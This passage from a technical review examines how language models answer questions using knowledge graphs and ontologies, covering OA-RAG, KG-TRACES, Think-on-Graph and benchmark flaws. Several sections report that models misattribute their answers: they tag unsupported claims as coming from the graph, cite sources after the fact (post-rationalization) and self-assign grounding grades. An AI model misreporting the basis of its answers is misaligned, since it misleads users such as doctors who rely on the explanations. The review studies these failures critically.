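In *The Path Matters*, Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) used this measure on eight small language models. At each node, the model was given the available triples and either chose one or stopped. On 101 questions about family relationships, Ministral 3 8B reached a right answer more often than Gemma 4 E4B (94.1% against 91.1%), but Gemma's paths were closer to the intended ones (0.158 edits on average, against 0.208). So accuracy and path fidelity can rank models differently. The accuracy gap is only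 three questions, though, and on a larger benchmark Ministral was best on both measures.

The researchers then put the three strongest models into a search like Think-on-Graph's. Qwen3 8B had the most accurate answers:

| Paths kept | Right answers | Best path ended at a right answer | Average edit distance | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 1.29 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 69.3% | 39.3% | 1.68 | 13.0 |

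With three paths, the model answered at least 30% of the questions correctly even though its top-ranked path did not end at the answer. Not all of these answers need have come from the model's parametric knowledge, since some may have been on the second or third path, which the measure ignores. With only one path, the gap between correct answers and correct top paths shrinks to about 15 points, and some of the remaining cases may be searches that reached the right answer and continued past it. But a user shown only the top path would often see one that does not end at the answer.

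The elaborate search was also worse at navigation than the simple procedure, in which Qwen3 saw one worked example and then chose one triple at a time. With the simple procedure, Qwen3 reached a right answer 82.4% of the time and needed only 2.4 calls. The prompts also differed, so the search may not account for the whole difference.

Cattaneo and colleagues found a similar gap with a stronger model. They built a benchmark, GTSQA, in which the triples needed for each question are known, and had GPT-5-mini write the final answers for every method:

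| Method | Right answers | Retrieved triples contained a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini without a graph | 31.4% | – |
| Plan-on-Graph | 41.7% | 35.8% |
| Think-on-Graph | 53.0% | 36.1% |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 67.5% | 72.9% |

Think-on-Graph answered at least 17% of the questions correctly even though the answer wasn't in the triples it had retrieved. Many of these cases may resemble the Canberra example, where the path supplied a clue and the model supplied the rest. Plan-on-Graph often stopped too early because the model wrongly judged that it had enough evidence.

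Reasoning on Graphs did better, and its answers were usually among the triples it retrieved. But it had trained on this benchmark's training questions, while the other two methods had no training. It also retrieved 72 triples per question on average, far too many for most users to read as an explanation, while Think-on-Graph retrieved 8.

### Tagging each claim with its source

A model that mixes triples with parametric knowledge could at least mark which is which. In KG-TRACES, Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write out its reasoning and tag each step as coming from the knowledge graph or as inferred.

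To check the tags, Wu and colleagues removed them from the answers to 300 questions and had another language model judge whether the paths given to KG-TRACES supported each claim:

| Tag | Claims | Supported by the given paths |
|---|---|---|
| From the graph | 1,745 | 81.0% |
| Inferred | 814 | 26.0% |

The tags are informative, but they are often wrong on claims that the paths don't support, which is where users need them most. The judge found 933 such claims, and 331 (35%) had the graph tag, so a user who trusted the tag would mistake them for facts from the graph. A program could catch many of these errors by searching the given paths for each tagged claim.

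Even a correct tag shows only that a claim matches a triple, not that the model used the triple. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because Wu and colleagues made the training examples by giving a larger model the question, the paths and the correct answer, and asking it to write the reasoning. KG-TRACES therefore learned from reasoning written to support a known answer, as people's rationalisations are. The tags don't seem to improve the model's answers either. When Wu and colleagues trained it without tags, it got 68.1% right on ComplexWebQuestions using paths from the graph, compared with 65.6% with tags.

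### When the benchmark is wrong

Most of these comparisons use WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions. WebQSP consists mainly of questions that people typed into Google, and ComplexWebQuestions builds on it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked samples of both by hand in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*. They judged 52% of 100 WebQSP examples and 49.33% of 300 ComplexWebQuestions examples to be correct. The margins of error are about 10 and 6 percentage points, so even at the upper limits, more than a third of the examples in each dataset would be incorrect.

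Some listed answers are wrong, such as "2005" for "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Some questions are ambiguous ("What does George Wilson do for a living?") or have no factual answer ("What to do today in Atlanta with kids?"). Exact matching can also mark correct answers wrong. A system that answers "Australian dollar" to a question about the name of Australia's currency gets no credit, because the expected answer is "AUD".

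KG-TRACES can still score 87.1% on WebQSP partly because many lists of answers are incomplete rather than entirely wrong, and a system has to match only one entry. More worryingly, a system can match an outdated label by following outdated triples. For "Who is the president of Peru now?", WebQSP lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. A system that relies on Freebase can be marked correct for naming him, while a model with more recent knowledge is marked wrong, so such questions make the graph look more useful than it is.

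Small differences between methods are therefore hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues report that KG-TRACES beat the published result of Reasoning on Graphs on WebQSP by 1.4 points (87.1% against 85.7%), a margin much smaller than the share of doubtful labels. The large gaps in grounding rate are more reliable because that measure doesn't use the labels.

New benchmarks may help, though the researchers who build them have an interest in finding fault with the old ones. Zhang and colleagues generated a replacement and judged 96% of a sample to be accurate. Cattaneo and colleagues, who built a competing benchmark called GTSQA, then pointed out that 9.4% of Zhang's test questions contain their own answer.

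The graph supplied with a benchmark can also make navigation look easier than it is. In *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested this on PathQuestion, whose creators had cut the graph down to 3,377 triples around the questions. When they ran the same questions on the larger source graph of 375,444 triples, accuracy and path fidelity both fell substantially. Valid answers that are in the larger graph but not listed in the benchmark explained only part of the loss. A company with millions of triples should therefore expect worse navigation than results on a trimmed graph suggest.

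### Changing the graph

None of the measures so far shows whether an answer depends on the triples. Testing that means changing the triples and seeing whether the answer changes, as with the warfarin in Ana's record. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, did this with six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt contained about 50 triples from Wikidata, another public knowledge graph, including those on the path to the answer, so the models didn't search a graph themselves. Canedo then replaced these triples with those for a different question, or removed them.

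He used two kinds of instructions. The strict prompt told the model to answer using only the facts provided, while the permissive one also allowed it to use its own knowledge. The average F1 scores, from 0 to 1, were:

| Triples in the prompt | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| For the right question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| For a different question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

(The 0.299 comes from a slightly different prompt, which simply asked the model to answer as well as it could.)

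With permissive instructions, the model kept more than a third of its original score even with no relevant triples. Nearly all of that remaining score came from parametric knowledge. With the wrong triples, the model scored 0.551 on questions it could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. In these cases, an interface that displayed the retrieved triples as the explanation would show unrelated facts.

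With strict instructions, the score fell almost to zero, so the right answers depended on having suitable triples in the prompt. A model following the instructions may read the answer off the triples, or it may already have the answer stored and use the triples only to check that the instructions permit it; the scores would be the same either way. Even when the models had the right triples, about 9% of the triples they cited didn't match any in the prompt.

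To test whether the model is reading the graph, one could change a triple so that the path leads to a different answer and see whether the model gives that answer. Canedo notes that he did not choose his replacement triples to conflict with the correct answer, so his experiment can't settle this. He cites earlier work in which deliberately misleading triples cut the F1 of Reasoning on Graphs from 70% to 38%. The triples clearly influence that system, but the drop alone doesn't show that it followed the false path.

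Canedo also retracts one of his findings because a difference in prompts had distorted his comparison of models with and without a graph. At first, the graph seemed to make answers worse on questions that took three or four hops. But he had given the strict prompt only to the models with a graph, while those without one could use their stored knowledge. When he gave both groups the strict prompt, the graph helped on questions of up to three hops, and the result for four hops was inconclusive.

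The effect of wrong triples also varied by model. GPT-5 scored slightly higher with them than with no triples (0.387 against 0.334), while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027, so results from one model are a poor guide to how another will perform. Stronger models have since appeared, and the studies of graph search mostly used small ones. GPT-5.4-mini, the most recent model in Liu and colleagues' study, raised their method's grounding rate on questions with constraints from 61.9 to 77.3, but they did not run Think-on-Graph or Plan-on-Graph with it. If newer models store more facts, they will also be able to answer more questions about public graphs without reading them. Testing on private records or invented facts would be fairer.

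The Oscar question would also work well for this. Researchers could change Steven Spielberg's nationality to French in a copy of the graph and run each system again. If Compositional Chain-of-Relations completes its query, Spielberg has to disappear from the list. If he stays, it should be clear from the log that the model did the filtering. With Think-on-Graph, he might stay on the list even though the path to his name is accurate.

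## OA-RAG: a language model that consults an ontology reasoner

A language model that searches a knowledge graph has to draw its own conclusions from the triples it finds. OA-RAG (Yang, Chen and Gao, 2026), a system from October 2026, lets the model leave some of these inferences to a reasoner. The model answers a question, lists its evidence and grades how strongly the evidence supports the answer. Users should be able to tell from the grade whether an answer follows logically from the ontology or rests partly on the model's parametric knowledge, but the model assigns the grade itself, after it has settled on the answer.

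### From a first answer to a graded one

RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching information and adding it to a model's prompt. OA-RAG does this in stages:

1. The model thinks about the question without the ontology and gives a first answer if it can.
2. It then gets access to the ontology. It writes one query at a time and reads the result before deciding what to do next, with a limit of ten queries.
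3. A program discards failed and empty results. The model answers again, using the question, the remaining results and its draft. If no results remain, it answers from its parametric knowledge.
4. The model lists the results that its answer relies on and chooses a grounding level.

The queries use a simplified form of SPARQL with names in quotation marks:

```
DESCRIBE "Halothane hepatitis"
ASK { "Halothane hepatitis" "causative agent" "Halothane" }
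SELECT ?x WHERE { ?x "causative agent" "Halothane" }
```

DESCRIBE fetches a concept's record, including its definition, parents, children and relations. ASK checks whether the ontology entails a statement, here that every case of halothane hepatitis is caused by halothane. SELECT lists the concepts that meet one or more conditions.

A reasoner called Whelk computes the entailments in advance, and the system stores each conclusion of the form A ⊑ ∃r.B as a triple linking the two classes. A query with a gap for the bleeding itself, which returned nothing in the warfarin example, can therefore return an answer.

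If ASK returns "not entailed", the prompt states that the ontology may be incomplete and the statement may still be true. If the model uses an unknown name, it receives the five closest names in the ontology. If a SELECT query finds nothing, the system runs a keyword search through the records instead.

The four grounding levels are:

| Level | What it should mean |
|---|---|
| Entailed | The answer follows from the results by strict logic, with nothing added |
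| Supported | The answer is a reasonable inference from the results, perhaps combined with the model's own knowledge |
| Related | The results are relevant but not enough to reach the answer |
| Unrelated | The results have essentially nothing to do with the question or the answer |

### The halothane question

One medical exam question describes a woman with liver damage five days after an emergency appendectomy. She had inhaled an anaesthetic and later received a unit of red blood cells. A biopsy showed massive death of liver tissue, and 13% of her white blood cells were eosinophils, which often increase in allergic reactions.

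The model first blamed the transfusion, on the theory that red blood cells had broken down and released haemoglobin that poisoned the liver. Its fourth and last query was DESCRIBE "Halothane hepatitis", which returned a record with these entries:

```
parents:          Drug-induced hepatitis; Poisoning caused by halothane
causative agent:  Halothane
finding site:     Liver structure
```

The model then switched to the correct answer, an adverse effect of the anaesthetic.

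A doctor can check the record, but these entries state what causes halothane hepatitis, not how to recognise it. The model matched this patient to that disease on its own, so by OA-RAG's definitions the evidence could make the answer "supported" at best. The query was also just a lookup, since the model didn't use the reasoner to prove anything about the case.

The ontology contributed more in a second example, about the disease "blind staggers", because it supplied the fact that the model had got wrong. The model at first associated the disease with molybdenum, but SNOMED CT lists "blind staggers" as another name for selenium poisoning.

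### Turning axioms into questions

To test the system on logical reasoning, Yang and colleagues generated questions from the Gene Ontology, SNOMED CT and FoodOn, an ontology of foods. They made each question by hiding one part of an entailed statement. For example, the Gene Ontology entails that mesoderm formation is part of mesoderm morphogenesis, so one question asks what mesoderm formation is part of. Of the six options, mesoderm morphogenesis and the broader tissue morphogenesis are correct, and the model has to select both and nothing else.

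Open questions have no options and ask for concepts that meet two to four conditions, such as biological processes that negatively regulate signalling and also regulate a particular signalling pathway. An answer is correct if it contains at least one correct concept and no wrong ones. Each ontology supplied 300 multiple-choice and 200 open questions.

A second version of the test has almost the same questions but moves the relations out of the axioms and into the text definitions. Applied to SNOMED CT's definition of appendicitis, the change would look roughly like this:

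```
before:  Appendicitis ≡ Inflammation ⊓ ∃hasLocation.Appendix
after:   Appendicitis ⊑ Inflammation
         text: "Every appendicitis has location some appendix."
```

The reasoner can no longer infer where appendicitis occurs, but anyone who reads the definition can. Yang and colleagues removed 23 questions that the change had made unanswerable or that the reasoner could still answer alone, so a difference in scores between the versions mostly reflects whether the facts are written in logic or in prose.

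The formal version suits OA-RAG well because a reasoner computed the correct answers from the same ontology that OA-RAG queries. A perfect translation of an open question into a SELECT query would therefore always give the correct answer. The test measures how well a language model translates questions into queries, not whether the ontology is right.

### What the reasoner added

The third test consists of 6,781 questions from six medical question sets, most of them exams, with SNOMED CT as the ontology. These are the scores with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, in percent. The exam column averages the six sets:

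| Method | Formal, multiple choice | Formal, open | Text, multiple choice | Text, open | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56.4 | 8.3 | 56.7 | 8.6 | 79.5 |
| OA-RAG's first step only | 63.6 | 9.2 | 63.9 | 9.4 | 84.7 |
| Agent that searches the ontology as text | 69.2 | 31.5 | 65.3 | 32.9 | 83.1 |
| Agent that searches medical textbooks | 40.9 | 1.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 85.2 |
| OA-RAG | 79.9 | 62.0 | 73.7 | 23.2 | 84.9 |

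On formal open questions, OA-RAG scored almost twice as high as the best rival. Its first step alone scored 9.2%, so most of its correct answers depended on the ontology. The score ranged from 34.0% on FoodOn to 89.5% on SNOMED CT.

When the facts were in text, OA-RAG's score on open questions fell to 23.2%, below the simpler agent's 32.9%. The biggest gap was on the Gene Ontology, where the model's exact queries found a correct concept for 106 of 200 questions in the formal version but only 15 in the text version. OA-RAG gave no answer to 62.5% of these questions. The simpler agent has no reasoner to query, so it goes straight to searching the definitions. OA-RAG's weakness on text is a serious limitation because experts have written down far more medical knowledge in prose than in axioms.

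On the medical exams, the ontology added almost nothing to accuracy. OA-RAG beat the model alone by about five points, but nearly all of that gain came from its first step, which tells the model to think before answering. Corrections like the one about halothane must have been rare, or new mistakes must have cancelled most of them out. Qwen3.5-9B made only two queries per exam question on average, and 84% of them were DESCRIBE, so it used the ontology mainly to look things up.

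The agent that searches textbooks scored slightly higher on the exams, but it processed ten times as much text per question (96,700 tokens against 9,700), so ontology records are a much more compact source. OA-RAG also needed no new records, because other people had spent decades building SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology.

### Finding the right entry

Yang and colleagues traced which axioms or definitions each generated question required. Across both versions and both language models they tested, OA-RAG retrieved all the required evidence for 61.7% of multiple-choice questions but only 23.6% of open ones, which have no answer options to suggest search terms. When it did find the evidence, the model cited it for at least 95% of multiple-choice questions and 78% of open ones, so the main bottleneck was retrieval.

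Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, found the same bottleneck in a different task. A text may report that the drug lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia when the question asks for the specific disease, familial hyperlipidemia. An ontology can list the specific diseases in the hyperlipidemia family. When the program started from the right family, the list contained a correct answer for 98.5% of 410 such facts. But matching names in the text identified the right family for only 19.8% of the facts, and letting a language model choose the family raised this to 30.0%.

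They also found that vague evidence can do harm. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were less likely to say that they couldn't answer when a passage named the disease family than when it gave no relevant information, and about half of the additional answers were wrong. In OA-RAG, merely related evidence could likewise make a model more likely to guess.

Exact queries have an advantage when several conditions must hold at once. In *OntologyBench*, Zhang, Wasserman and Zhu (2026) gave retrieval systems three symptoms and had them rank diseases that cause all three. A method that uses the ontology's structure scored 0.739 out of 1. Systems that compare the meaning of texts did substantially worse and often returned diseases that fitted only some of the symptoms. Re-ranking the candidates with language models helped little or not at all, even with GPT-5.4-mini. In OA-RAG, one SELECT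 query can check every condition. With Llama-3-8B, an older and weaker model, OA-RAG's accuracy on formal open questions was 46.3% for both two and three conditions and still 42.4% for four.

### How much a grounding level tells the user

On the exams, 94.9% of the answers Qwen3.5-9B labelled entailed were correct, compared with 82.1% of those it labelled supported and 72.1% of the rest. These grounding levels are a useful warning, since a doctor would have good reason to check answers in the last group more carefully.

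The top figure probably comes from very few answers, though. The standard sizes of the six question sets add up to exactly 6,781, and with those sizes OA-RAG got about 76% of the questions right overall. (The 84.9% in the table is higher because it weights each set equally, and the largest set was also the hardest.) The three accuracy rates are consistent with 76% only if the model labelled roughly 1% of its answers as entailed, or at most about a hundred.

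The labels may also reflect how easy a question is. A question about a well-known disease is easier to answer from memory, and its record is easier to find. Comparing the accuracy of the model's first answers across the same groups would test this. If the first answers to the "entailed" questions were already about 95% correct, the label would indicate that the questions were easy, not that the ontology helped.

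The labels also don't mean the same thing for every model. Llama-3-8B was less accurate than Qwen3.5-9B on every test, yet it labelled more of its answers across the three tests as entailed or supported (70.0% against 53.2%). Llama-3-8B made more queries on the exams, so it may have had more evidence to cite, but it may also just apply the labels more loosely.

The reasoner, instead of the model, could decide when to apply the "entailed" label, at least when the evidence is formal. A program would translate the answer into an axiom and check whether the cited facts entail it. ASK currently returns even correct verdicts without the axioms that justify them. The pinpointing programs developed for SNOMED CT could add those axioms.

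### Does the answer depend on the evidence?

OA-RAG's prompt for evidence begins "Your answer above is final; do not change it." The model then selects the query results it supposedly relied on. This selection can't have influenced the answer, although the results themselves may have.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited source supports the statement and affected what the model wrote. They call citations unfaithful by design if a separate search adds them after the answer is complete. OA-RAG avoids this because it cites only results that were in the model's context when it answered. But a model can still answer from parametric knowledge and then cite whichever result fits, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. In their experiment, this happened with up to 57% of citations.

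Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with better controls and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers copied four words of this answer into a summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again, it gave the same answer but cited the summary. This happened with 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers were no more faithful overall.

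These experiments used passages of text, so the rates may not apply to ontology records. But they involved a similar task and a model from the same family as Qwen3.5-9B, which is reason enough not to trust OA-RAG's evidence lists without checking them.

The usual test of removing the evidence and running the model again would take little extra work, because OA-RAG already separates the queries from the final answer. For the halothane question, researchers could delete the record of halothane hepatitis and the draft answer based on it, then repeat only the last stages to see whether the model again gave the transfusion as the cause. In the meantime, the system could at least show users its first answer, so they can see whether consulting the ontology changed it.

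### Other ways to combine ontologies and language models

Developers can also train a model on an ontology so that it can answer questions without querying it. In *OntoTune*, Liu, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B to write about medical concepts twice, first with information from SNOMED CT in the prompt and then without. Where the two texts differed most, they trained the model to produce the first version without that information in the prompt. This raised its average score on the same six medical question sets from 56.9% to 58.7%. Only 8,275 of the 367,978 concepts came with a definition, so the model had to write the missing ones, and some of the training text came from its own prior knowledge.

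OA-RAG scored 62.8% on these sets with the same Llama model, but its first step alone reached 61.9%, so most of its lead over OntoTune does not come from querying the ontology. The gap is much larger on formal open questions, where OA-RAG got 45.0% and the best version of OntoTune got 11.2%. This comparison is slightly unfair to OntoTune, which had been trained on only one of the three ontologies. The drawback of training for explanation is that the model can't show which axiom an answer came from. Someone also has to retrain the model if SNOMED CT's editors correct an error.

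A small ontology can go directly into the prompt. *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, by Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues, tested this with an ontology of pizzas, including facts that a reasoner had inferred, and scored the models' answers by their similarity to reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 45.7 to 60.3. Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 46.4 to 55.2 when the ontology was in one notation but fell to 39.7 with another, although the content was the same and a reasoner would draw the same conclusions from both. The study had only 51 questions, and its method can't extend to SNOMED CT, which is far too large for a prompt.

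Babaei Giglou and colleagues also describe earlier systems that use a reasoner to check the language model's output. The model makes a statement, a program translates it into logic, and an OWL reasoner looks for contradictions with the ontology, which the model then tries to fix. This catches claims that violate an axiom, but many false claims don't contradict the ontology. For example, if a model wrongly stated that Ana's drug d2 was an anticoagulant, the reasoner would find no contradiction with the warfarin knowledge base.

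OG-RAG uses an ontology to organise documents and has no reasoner (Sharma, Kumar and Li, 2025). GPT-4o extracts facts from farming guides and news articles into the slots of an ontology, such as a crop's growing zone and recommended seeds. The system then retrieves small groups of related facts for each question. With GPT-4o writing the answers, OG-RAG scored 0.48 out of 1 for correctness on questions about soybeans, compared with 0.34 for the best rival method. The gain on wheat was much smaller, from 0.59 to 0.62.

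The OG-RAG paper also tested its explanations on people, which Yang and colleagues did not. Sixteen participants rated how well the retrieved facts supported an answer, giving OG-RAG an average of 3.46 out of 4 and ordinary retrieval from text 2.67. They were also faster with OG-RAG, taking 44 seconds rather than 61, but the margins of error overlap, so this difference may be due to chance. The study shows that people found OG-RAG's facts easier to match to the answer, but it does not show that GPT-4o used those facts.

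There is some evidence that language models need help with the logic. *OntoURL* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open models on questions from 40 ontologies and found them good at understanding the content but weak at reasoning over it. Models have improved greatly since then, and none of these studies connects an OWL reasoner to a frontier model of 2026. A stronger model would probably write better queries, since Qwen3.5-9B already found much more of the required evidence than Llama-3-8B did. But it would also contain more medical knowledge, so the ontology would add even less on public exams. Private or invented facts would therefore be a fairer test here too.
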